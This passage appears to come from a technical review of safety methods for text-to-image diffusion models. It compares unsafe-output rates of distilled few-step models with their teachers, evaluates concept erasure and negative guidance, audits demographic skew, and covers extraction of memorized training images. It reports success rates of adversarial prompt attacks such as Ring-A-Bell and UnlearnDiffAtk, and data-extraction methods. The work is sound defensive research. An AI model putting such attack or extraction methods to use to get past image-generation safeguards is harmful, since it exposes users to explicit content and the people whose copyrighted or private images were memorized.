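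Ziv and Sharif compared teachers and students without any safeguard. Their first pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which takes 28 steps, and its Turbo version, which takes four. For FLUX, they distilled their own four-step student from FLUX.1 dev, because nobody outside Black Forest Labs knows which model schnell was distilled from. Their method, SCFM, trains the student to replace two small jumps with one larger one. They removed images with high unsafe scores from the training data, so explicit training images are unlikely to explain any rise in unsafe output.

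They drew 1,000 prompts at random from NSFW-56k, a set of sexually explicit prompts, and generated five images for each. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's safety checker scored the images. The table gives the share of flagged images, and the share of prompts for which at least one of the five images was flagged:

| Model | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, prompts | Safety checker, images | Safety checker, prompts |
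|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM student | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

NudeNet flagged images from Turbo a third more often than those from its teacher, and images from the FLUX student 28% more often than those from its teacher. The two detectors gave very different rates, but both rates were higher for the distilled model in each pair. No people labelled the images, so part of the gap between teacher and student could come from the detectors having different error rates on the two models' images.

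Failures cluster by prompt, with some prompts producing nudity repeatedly and others rarely or never. If each of the five images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an independent 24.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be $1-(1-0.243)^5$, or 75%, but the observed share was 52.4%. Turbo failed on more prompts than its teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It also had more flagged images per failing prompt, with an average of 2.8 out of five compared with 2.3 for the teacher.

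Schnell does not fit the pattern. NudeNet flagged 23.5% of its images, a slightly lower rate than for FLUX.1 dev. Ziv and Sharif left Schnell out of the main comparison because dev may not be its teacher. That is reasonable, but Schnell's result still shows that a few-step model can be no worse than the closest slow one. Results on violent prompts were also mixed. Q16 flagged 56.4% of Turbo's images and 62.3% of its teacher's, but 59.7% of the FLUX student's images and 54.6% of its teacher's.

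*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) reports similar results for a four-step student of FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, the student had a higher attack success rate than FLUX.1-lite with eight steps (70.9% against 64.6%), but on MMA-Diffusion its rate was much lower (41.7% against 66.5%). The effect of distillation on safety seems to depend on the model, the method and the prompts, so a developer can't infer a student's unsafe rate from its teacher's.

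Ziv and Sharif also tested step count alone by running the slow models with 16 steps instead of the default 28 or 50. The unsafe rate rose in 14 of 16 comparisons between the default and reduced settings, which covered models with and without concept erasure. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the rate measured with NudeNet rose only from 24.3% to 24.9%, which could be chance. For FLUX.1 dev, it rose from 25.6% to 28.1%, still well below the student's 32.8%.

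### Concept erasure as indirect evidence

The defences that Ziv and Sharif tested edit the weights, so they say little directly about guidance during sampling. The two are related, though. ESD, for example, trains the network to output what negative guidance would have produced, using the same difference between prompted and empty-text predictions. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure, and the reduction from the same model without erasure:

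| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX SCFM student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8.2% (down 66%) | 15.0% (down 53%) | 5.7% (down 78%) | 8.4% (down 74%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (down 39%) | 29.9% (down 7%) | 8.2% (down 68%) | 16.3% (down 50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (down 24%) | 22.5% (down 30%) | 21.1% (down 18%) | 27.8% (down 15%) |

After erasure, every student was still less safe than its teacher, but part of that gap had existed beforehand. ESD removed nearly the same proportion of nudity from the FLUX student as from FLUX.1 dev, and UCE removed a larger proportion from Turbo than from its teacher. EraseAnything failed most clearly, with almost no effect on Turbo.

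Ziv and Sharif suspect that the distorted difference is one cause. An obvious remedy is to set the guidance input to 1 during erasure, which is possible only on FLUX.1 dev and their own student. This made EraseAnything worse on both, raising the remaining rate from 8.2% to 13.8% on dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on the student. So the difference's extra length doesn't seem to weaken erasure, though its changed direction may. They describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

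The other suspected cause is sensitivity to changes in the noisy latent. The same small change altered schnell's prediction about 4.8 times as much as dev's, and Turbo's 1.8 times as much as its teacher's. The SCFM student was no more sensitive than dev. Sensitivity also matters for guidance, because each push changes the latent that the next step starts from.

DICE, an erasure method for few-step models, builds on these two findings. It keeps an ESD-style loss but trains at noise levels spread evenly between pure noise and a finished image, because a student's own schedule puts most of its steps at high noise, where the distortion is worst. A second loss keeps the edited model close to the unedited student. Training takes about five minutes on an Nvidia H100.

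DICE lowered the share of images NudeNet flagged from 32.3% to 3.2% on Turbo, from 23.5% to 4.6% on schnell and from 32.8% to 5.3% on the SCFM student, with little loss on a score that predicts human preference. The measured improvement depends heavily on the detector, since the safety checker still flagged 43.1% of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66.5%. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimizes prompts with access to the model's weights, still succeeded on 45.5% of its prompts against schnell with DICE, compared with 87.9% without it.

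### Direct tests of guidance on few-step models

Few studies directly test sampling-time safeguards on distilled models. None of the studies cited here runs SLD on a few-step model. *SAFREE* (2024) reports results for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and two video models, ZeroScope and CogVideoX, all of which take many steps.

Negative guidance can still work after guidance distillation alone, as in FLUX.1 dev. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) applies a modified negative prompt, TraSCE, to that model and reports much less nudity on four sets of attack prompts, with about the same image quality on ordinary captions. SAFREE's results on FLUX are less consistent. Nguyen and Patel found that it gave FLUX.1 dev little protection, but in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) it cut nudity detections on a FLUX model from 460 to 166.

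Choi and Yoon provide the main few-step test. They ran FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and its distilled student with four, and counted an attack as successful when NudeNet's probability of nudity was above 0.6. They compared their own method, VESFlow, with SAFREE, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) and Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), retuning STG and SGF for few steps.

| Method | Eight steps: Ring-A-Bell | Eight steps: MMA-Diffusion | Four steps: Ring-A-Bell | Four steps: MMA-Diffusion |
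|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.6% | 66.5% | 70.9% | 41.7% |
| SAFREE | 64.6% | 66.2% | 57.0% | 34.0% |
| STG | 65.8% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 40.3% |
| SGF | 72.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% |

SAFREE had no effect with eight steps and a small effect with four. Its performance probably depends more on the text encoder than on the number of steps, as Nguyen and Patel argued. Choi and Yoon's measurements support this, since nudity-related prompts cluster tightly in CLIP's embeddings but spread out in T5's. SAFREE also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions by about 6% on both models.

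The other two methods, SGF and STG, do work less well with few steps. SGF normally acts during the first 20% of sampling, which according to Choi and Yoon leaves it no active step in a four-step sampler, so they let it act throughout. It also adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has few steps in which to remove it. On the eight-step model, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell with SGF fell from 81.0% to 60.8% as they reduced the added noise to zero. STG leaves the image unchanged whenever NudeNet misses the nudity in the estimated image. When Choi and Yoon increased the number of steps, the methods that steer the sampling path tended to improve, which is the most direct evidence that these safeguards need enough steps to work.

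VESFlow avoids the unconditional prediction altogether. A classifier $g$ estimates the probability that the predicted clean image $\bar x$ is unsafe, and the method adds to the velocity

$$\Delta v=\frac{t}{1-t}\,\frac{\nabla_{\bar x}\, g(\bar x)}{1-g(\bar x)}$$

multiplied by a strength setting. Since the sampler moves against the velocity, this pushes the image towards lower $g$. The first factor is infinite at $t=1$, where sampling starts, so Choi and Yoon cap it. With a cap at $t=0.95$ and four evenly spaced steps, it is about 16.7, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3, so the first step carries 80% of the total weight. Skipping that step raised the Ring-A-Bell rate on the eight-step model from 26.6% to 58.2%. A shortened SLD warm-up would skip exactly this step.

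When active, VESFlow increased the time per image from 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. A filter first compares the prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the guidance for harmless prompts. The method needs a classifier for each kind of harm. On violent prompts, 42.8% of attacks still succeeded with eight steps and 49.6% with four. Here too, the team that designed the method tuned its competitors.

### Negative prompts inside the attention layers

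Other researchers have tried to restore ordinary negative prompts. Running CFG with a negative prompt on a few-step model fails. *VSF* shows a Canadian winter landscape that Turbo generated in four steps at a scale of 2.8, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake is still there, and the trees are badly oversaturated. With so few steps, the predictions for the two prompts correspond to two separate pictures, and subtracting one from the other produces a mixture of the two.

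The alternative is to subtract earlier, inside the network's attention layers. These layers compare each patch of the image with every word of the prompt and give the patch information from the words in proportion to how well they match. The words' "keys" determine the match, and their "values" are the information the patch receives. Let $Z^+$ be what a patch receives from the ordinary prompt and $Z^-$ what it receives from the negative one. Both are computed from the same patch features, so the two terms in the subtraction describe the same picture.

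*Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) introduced the first of these methods, NASA, which uses $Z^+-\alpha Z^-$ with $\alpha$ usually between 0 and 1. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (NAG, 2025) extrapolates as CFG does, with $Z^++\phi\,(Z^+-Z^-)$. It then limits the length of the result relative to $Z^+$ and blends it with $Z^+$, which keeps the values close to those the network received in training.

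Value Sign Flip, the method in *VSF*, joins the two prompts into one and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K^+\oplus K^-)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)(V^+\oplus -\alpha V^-)$$

Here $Q$ represents the image patches, $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $\oplus$ joins two lists. The strength now adapts to the picture. At $\alpha=1$, a patch that puts 90% of its attention on the ordinary prompt and 10% on the negative one collects $0.9V^+-0.1V^-$. A patch where the unwanted object is forming might put 60% on the negative prompt and collect $0.4V^+-0.6V^-$. The method needs only one pass through the network, with a slightly longer prompt.

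Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, subtract only the part of $Z^-$ at right angles to $Z^+$:

$$\hat Z=Z^+-\alpha\left(Z^--\frac{\langle Z^-,Z^+\rangle}{\|Z^+\|^2}\,Z^+\right)$$

If $Z^+=(1,0)$ and $Z^-=(0.6,0.8)$, NASA at $\alpha=0.5$ gives $(0.7,-0.4)$, which reduces the component along the ordinary prompt's direction from 1 to 0.7. The orthogonal version gives $(1,-0.4)$, which leaves that component unchanged. APG applies a similar projection to the clean-image estimate to reduce oversaturation.

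*VSF* compares the first three methods on 200 deliberately difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels. A vision-language model judged whether each image followed the prompt and left out the unwanted part, and how good it looked. The slow comparison model used CFG with a negative prompt and 28 steps.

| Method | Followed the prompt | Left out the unwanted part | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
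| No negative guidance | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| CFG, 28 steps | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |
| NAG | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger setting | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |

Value Sign Flip on a few-step model did better than CFG on the slow model, which suggests that a few-step model can recover what it lost in distillation. NASA's result comes from a reimplementation, because its code was not yet public. In a small human-labeled check of 20 images per method, Value Sign Flip at the quality setting left out the unwanted part in 55% of images, compared with 25% for the stronger NAG and 15% for NASA. Writing the negation into the prompt works badly even on a large, slow model. Qwen-Image left out the unwanted part in 10% of images when the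 prompt contained the negation, and in 19% with a separate negative prompt.

Ko and colleagues built a different benchmark of 200 cases in which the model tends to add an object the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". They report that their method had the best trade-off between removing the object and preserving the rest of the image, on both FLUX.1 dev and four-step schnell. They compared it with Value Sign Flip and with adding "without" and the object's name to the prompt, among other methods. On dev, it removed the unwanted object at least 15% better than earlier methods. In a survey, 111 people accepted 70.8% of its images as matching the prompt without the unwanted object, against 46.2% for NAG and 36.4% for CFG. The survey images also appear to come from dev, so the survey doesn't test the few-step model.

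Both benchmarks use harmless objects, and neither study reports results on nudity or violence. A bathroom can be drawn without a bathtub, but an attack prompt asks for the content that the safeguard should remove. Drawing a bicycle without wheels is closer to that conflict, and even the strong setting of Value Sign Flip failed in almost half of those images.

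## Audits and corrections of demographic skew during sampling

Guidance can also change who appears in an image. When a prompt names an occupation but no gender or skin colour, the model has to fill in both, and it often fills them in the same way every time. This pattern can't be seen in a single image, so researchers generate many images for each prompt and count how often each gender and skin colour appears.

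### Early audits of occupations and traits

Counting generated people by gender or ethnicity requires labels, but these people have no actual gender or ethnicity to check the labels against. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) avoided labelling individual faces. The team generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, and grouped the images into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated portraits for 146 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, and assigned each portrait to one of the clusters. One cluster, made up mostly of images from prompts for white people and for men or people of unstated gender, contained 40% of the portraits.

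Luccioni and colleagues also ranked the occupations by the share of women who hold them in the United States and divided them into five groups. The table compares that share with the share of portraits in clusters linked to the word "woman":

| Occupation group | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
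| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the workforce's share of women in the most male- and female-dominated occupations but showed too few women in the occupations in between. In the occupations with the highest share of Black workers (22.1% on average), the clusters linked to Black identity held 16.8% of Stable Diffusion's portraits and only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

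In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations and labelled each image with the gender and race whose average CLIP vector was nearest. The averages came from photographs of people who had stated their own identity. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce. All the generated flight attendants were female, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs.

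The same team tried ten descriptions of people and found that "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces. Rewording the prompt helped only sometimes. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, and adding "from diverse cultures" made images of software developers more varied but not images of terrorists.

The two audits differ on DALL-E. Luccioni and colleagues found it the most skewed of the three systems they tested, while Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders in its occupation images and attributed this to OpenAI's safeguards. Bianchi and colleagues based that observation on example images, not counts. The teams may also have tested different configurations, since OpenAI could change prompts or filters without outsiders knowing.

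### Audits of newer models

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five phrasings for each occupation and generated 20 images per phrasing with each model, 8,000 images in all. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 77.0% of the people as men in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, the share of women in the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on teachers and social workers, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

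The labels are the weak point of this audit. One of the two researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 87% to 99%. Even if the rate were 87% and every error labelled a woman as a man, men would still make up about 63% of all the images. But their share of the images for jobs traditionally held by women, the paper's more surprising result, would fall from 57.6% to about 45%. Bianchi and colleagues' method had labelled every nurse as female, whereas DeepFace labelled 35% of version 1.5's nurses as male. Gupta and Brown also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face. They generated all images at 512 by 512 pixels, although SDXL normally works at 1,024 by 1,024, which may have made SDXL's results worse.

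The newest commercial systems can have opposite gender skews. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent each of four neutral prompts 400 times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 400 times to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT Image's as men. GPT Image generated women in 0.8% of images for "a human being" but in 72.5% for "someone". DeepFace labelled about 96% of each system's people as white.

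Measuring skin tone directly is not much more reliable than using racial labels. Balestri corrected for lighting, compared facial skin colour with standard scales, and measured darker skin in Gemini's images of people than in GPT Image's. But Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush and warm make-up, which shift the reading towards darker tones. Make-up may therefore explain part of the difference between the systems.

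Results from other audits of current models vary with the prompts and the reference data. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that FLUX drew men in 98% of images for high-income prompts and 79% for low-income ones. *BAFIS* (2026), which used English and German prompts, found no such male majority in FLUX.1 dev. It also found no more gender skew in the models than in German labour statistics, but every model favoured white skin in both languages. An even gender split overall can hide opposite skews, as when a model draws only male engineers and only female nurses.

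Most of these audits test each model at one guidance scale. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the demographic mix can change with $w$, and that a correction that works at one scale may fail at another. This fits the loss of variety under strong guidance. Suppose 20% of the engineers a model generates at $w=1$ are women, and its implicit classifier assigns the label "engineer" half as much probability for those images as for the images of men. Under the tilted density, the share of women at $w=3$ would be $0.2\times0.25/(0.2\times0.25+0.8)$, or about 6%. CFG does not sample that density exactly, but the example shows how a guidance scale chosen for image quality could increase the skew.

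### Drawing an attribute for each image

Semantic guidance, from *SEGA* (2023), can steer a single image towards an attribute such as "female person" while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Besides the two predictions of ordinary CFG, the network makes a third one, $\epsilon_e$, for the attribute text. The sampler then uses

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_u+w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)+s\,m\,(\epsilon_e-\epsilon_u)$$

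where $s$ is the strength and $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 for the latent elements where $\epsilon_e-\epsilon_u$ is largest in size and 0 elsewhere. If the difference has the values 0.02, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.31, and the mask keeps the top half, then at $s=5$ the sampler adds −2.0 to the second element and 1.55 to the fourth and leaves the other two unchanged. A minus sign before the last term steers away from the attribute. Safe Latent Diffusion also acts only on selected elements, but it chooses them by comparing the prompt's prediction with the unsafe one.

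Always steering towards women would replace one skew with another. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, therefore draw the attribute at random for each image:

1. A lookup table, which the user or developer fills in, lists concepts that need correcting, such as "firefighter", with the attributes to vary.
2. If the prompt contains a listed concept, the software draws one attribute with the desired probability.
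3. Semantic guidance promotes that attribute and suppresses its opposite while the image forms.

The prompt itself stays the same. With two attribute texts, each step takes four network passes instead of two.

Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with over 150 occupations, and counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. Without it, the model's gender skew was larger than that of 1.8 million training images of the same occupations for 56% of occupations, similar for 22% and smaller for 22%. Fair Diffusion moved the median share of women towards the fair range for both female-leaning and male-leaning occupations.

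How close the result comes to the target depends on how often guidance succeeds. Let $b$ be the model's usual share of women, $q$ the probability of drawing "woman", and $a$ the share of images in which guidance produces the drawn attribute. If the remaining images follow the model's usual mix, the final share is $a\,q+(1-a)\,b$. For a prompt that usually yields 20% women:

| Success rate $a$ | Share of women with an even draw | Draw needed to reach 50% women |
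|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 60% | 38% | 70% |

Drawing the gender labels unevenly can make up for weak guidance, but only if someone has measured $a$ and $b$ for that prompt. If guidance succeeds in fewer than 37.5% of images, women will appear in fewer than half of them even if every draw is "woman".

Drawing attributes separately for each image also gives uneven results in small sets. Even with perfect guidance and equal odds for two genders, four images will all show the same gender one time in eight.

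### Steering a whole batch

*Balancing Act* (2024) introduced distribution guidance, which steers a batch of images toward a target demographic mix. It was designed for U-Nets, the networks used in Stable Diffusion up to SDXL, which compress the image's features in a narrow middle layer. Small classifiers predict a demographic attribute from that layer's features. At each step, the sampler averages the predictions over the batch, compares the average with the target mix, and uses the gradient of the mismatch to adjust the images.

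Suppose the classifier gives four unfinished images a 10%, 20%, 40% and 10% probability of showing a woman. The average is 20%, and the target is 50%. With a squared-error loss and a standard logistic classifier, each image gets a push proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.09. The third image gets the largest push because its probability is closest to 50%, so the method tends to alter the images that are easiest to change.

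Four androgynous faces, each scored at 50%, would also meet the target average. The method uses the classifier for steering as well as checking, so a classifier that misclassifies darker-skinned women, for example, would steer the batch to the wrong mix. Fair Diffusion needs a classifier only to check its results.

### Methods for diffusion transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are transformers that process image patches and prompt words together in a stack of layers, with no narrow middle layer to steer. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that adapting a U-Net method by adding the same learned direction in every layer made the images incoherent, whatever the prompt or starting noise. The paper's own method steers each person in a scene separately, because a single demographic draw for the whole image would make a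 group of doctors all alike.

Steering only a few layers may be enough to correct demographic skew. To choose the layers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairFlow*, ran pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic word, from the same starting noise, and copied one layer's image features from one run into the other. This changed the picture most at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1 dev, and at six layers in Stable Diffusion 3. For each of these layers, they trained a vector that shifts the features towards an attribute. During the first part of sampling, from $t=1$ to $t=0.7$, the sampler adds the vector and rescales the features to their original length.

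The method was tested on 100 occupations, with six images each. The fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one group appears. For gender, it equals twice the share of the rarer group. MUSIQ is an automatic rating of image quality, averaged here over the paper's tests for gender, race and both together.

| Method | FLUX.1 dev: gender | FLUX.1 dev: race | FLUX.1 dev: MUSIQ | SD 3: gender | SD 3: race | SD 3: MUSIQ |
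|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.735 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion, as prompt text | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.488 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.728 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.718 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.721 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.715 |

Without correction, the rarer gender made up only about 4% of FLUX's images. FairImagen, which projects the prompt's embedding onto a subspace meant to be neutral, changed little. FairFlow's gender score of 0.6 corresponds to a 30% share for the rarer gender. If the score is calculated separately for each occupation, six images with equal odds of each gender would score only 0.69 on average, so 0.6 could be fairly close to an even draw.

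Chen and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion by appending its instructions to the prompt, without semantic guidance, so the table doesn't show how SEGA would perform on a transformer. This version had the best gender score on Stable Diffusion 3 but ruined image quality, and it added 6.0 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for FairFlow. The choice of layers matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests, since steering at randomly chosen layers on Stable Diffusion 3 still reached 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race.

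*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) updates the prompt's embedding during sampling, using CLIP to evaluate the estimated clean image, much as Safe Text Embedding Guidance does to reduce nudity. *Debias Anything* (2026) argues that steering with a classifier or added text makes the images less varied, so a set could have the right share of women but show women who all look alike. Its method adds a separate term for diversity.

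### Equal shares, real shares or the user's choice

All these methods need a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Friedrich and colleagues aim for equal shares of women and men, while acknowledging that no definition of fairness is universal. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, strengthened the stereotypes, which is a reason not to match the current demographics of the workforce. The size of an equal share also depends on how many groups are counted. It would be a third with the three racial categories Bianchi and colleagues used, and a sixth with the six that Gupta and Brown's classifier returned.

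Gupta and Brown recommend comparing images with labour statistics, since a test against 50% can miss large departures from the real workforce. Using those statistics as a target for generated images, however, would keep women at 4% of construction workers. The statistics can also be ambiguous. About 29% of US janitors but 89% of housekeeping cleaners are women, and Gupta and Brown had to settle on 46% for the prompt "cleaner". Statistics also differ between countries, and users rarely specify a country in their prompts.

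A third option is to let the user choose. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a model to show 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. *FairGen* (2025) accepts any target mix and doesn't define which one is fair. Users can then choose a mix that suits their purpose, but those who don't choose one still get the developer's default. Users can also make a skew worse with the same control.

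### Prompts with a historical answer

Choosing a person's gender or race at random can be wrong when the prompt largely determines it. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a public backlash over historically inaccurate pictures, including German soldiers of the Second World War shown as people of various races. Chen and colleagues cite this as a failure of a deployed system. The cause was a product-level instruction, not guidance during sampling, but guidance can make the same mistake. If a prompt describes a group that was entirely male and the model already draws it correctly, Fair Diffusion with an even draw between men and women and a 90% success rate would make 45% of the people women, and a higher success rate would make the error larger.

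Fair Diffusion's lookup table offers some protection for prompts that depend on facts, because it corrects only the concepts on the list. It would still need to distinguish "a soldier" from "a German soldier in 1943", which simple word matching would not do. Chen and colleagues suggest that adjusting the steering strength would preserve such prompts, but they tested occupations, everyday captions and 50 complex scenes, not a set of historical prompts.

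## Extraction studies and sampling changes against copied training images

When a model has memorized a training image, the matching prompt produces a near-copy of it from almost any starting noise. The copy may infringe copyright or reveal a private photograph, and the user usually can't tell that it is a copy. Guidance multiplies the prompt's effect on the image, so most sampling-time remedies change either the guidance or the text it uses.

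### How researchers found the copies

Somepalli and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images with its training images and found that it reproduces some of them. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues first narrowed the search to captions of images that appear many times in the training data. They generated many images from each caption and looked for captions whose images were nearly identical. Different starting noises normally give different images, so a cluster of near-identical ones suggests memorization.

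The same team attacked models that were trained on CIFAR-10 and take no prompt, and recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.6% of the dataset. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this attack needed a known training set to search and several models trained on different parts of it. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, reports that "over a thousand" images were extracted from text-to-image models, but that number appears to come from the CIFAR-10 experiment.

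*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) recovered training images with several orders of magnitude fewer network passes than an earlier attack, because a memorized image often appears after a single denoising step. Some of the copies were exact. Others, which Webster calls template verbatims, keep most of a training image but change parts of it, such as the colour of a wall. These are harder to detect because comparing pixels directly fails.

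Duplicated training images are the best-documented cause of copying. According to *Responsible Diffusion*, extraction succeeds more often when the training data contain more copies of an image, and removing duplicates reduces memorization. Somepalli and colleagues found that very specific captions and visually simple images also raise the risk, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still copies images even though its developers had removed duplicates. Webster extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, and found template copies even in systems trained on de-duplicated data.

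None of the experiments below used FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, so they don't show how often current models copy training images.

### Detecting a memorized prompt at the first step

Midjourney once banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop users from recreating a famous copyrighted portrait, but other prompts could still produce it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, detect the problem inside the sampler instead. If a prompt leads to the same image from every starting noise, the text must be pushing unusually hard. They measure the push as the average length of the difference that CFG multiplies by $w$:

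$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_c(x_t)-\epsilon_u(x_t)\big\|_2$$

A large $d$ indicates memorization. The paper says to flag prompts whose value falls below a threshold, which must be a mistake. Ordinary CFG already computes both predictions, so the detector needs no extra network passes. The sum can also stop after the first step.

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on 2,000 ordinary prompts and 500 of Webster's memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random memorized prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. The last row shows results for the approach of Carlini and colleagues with a better measure of image similarity.

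| Detector | Images per prompt | Steps used | AUC | Memorized prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise difference | 1 | First | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| Noise difference | 4 | First | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Noise difference | 1 | First ten | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| Noise difference | 32 | First ten | 0.999 | 98.8% | 15.0 |
| Similarity among finished images | 16 | All 50 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |

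These results are strong, but memorized prompts are probably rare in practice. If one prompt in 1,000 were memorized, only about 7% of the prompts flagged by the detector in the first row would actually be memorized. A service would therefore do better to change the image than to refuse the request.

The threshold also has to be set for each model, because the difference is much larger in few-step models than in slow ones. On FLUX.1 dev, which normally makes no unconditional prediction, the detector would need an extra pass through the model.

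### Changing the tokens or the embedding

This difference can also identify which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues compute how strongly the difference would change if each token's embedding changed, and average this gradient over the steps. The tokens with the largest gradients are the likely triggers. Some are symbols or trivial words that a person would not suspect. In the paper's examples, changing the top two tokens broke the copying, while larger changes to the other words did not.

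Their automatic remedy adjusts the prompt's embedding without changing its words. Before sampling, it takes up to ten gradient steps to shrink the difference at the first denoising step, stopping early if the difference reaches a target. A lower target reduces copying more but moves the embedding further from what the user asked for. The adjustment takes at most six seconds and uses extra memory, but a service needs to run it only on flagged prompts. The resulting images matched the prompt better than those from an earlier remedy, which inserted random tokens into the prompt and sometimes added unwanted objects to the picture.

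These studies measure copying with SSCD, a network trained to recognize copied images. SSCD turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated image and the training image. Researchers usually count a generated image as a copy if it scores above 0.5.

### Waiting until the sample leaves the attraction basin

In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) change the timing of guidance. They describe an attraction basin, a region of noisy images from which CFG leads to the memorized picture. The basin is wide at high noise and narrows as sampling proceeds. In one example with 1,000 noise levels, starting CFG at level 779 or earlier in sampling gave the memorized image, while starting it one step later, at level 759, gave a new one.

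Their sampler works as follows:

1. Start with $w=0$, which ignores the prompt, and record the length of $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u$ at every step.
2. Wait for that length to fall steeply and reach its first low point.
3. Switch to ordinary CFG for the remaining steps.

On some fine-tuned models the drop came at the same step for every prompt, so switching at a fixed step was enough. On the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the step depended on both the prompt and the starting noise. If the drop comes late, few guided steps remain and the image may hardly follow the prompt. A second version, opposite guidance, therefore starts with a negative $w$, which pushes the sample out of the basin sooner.

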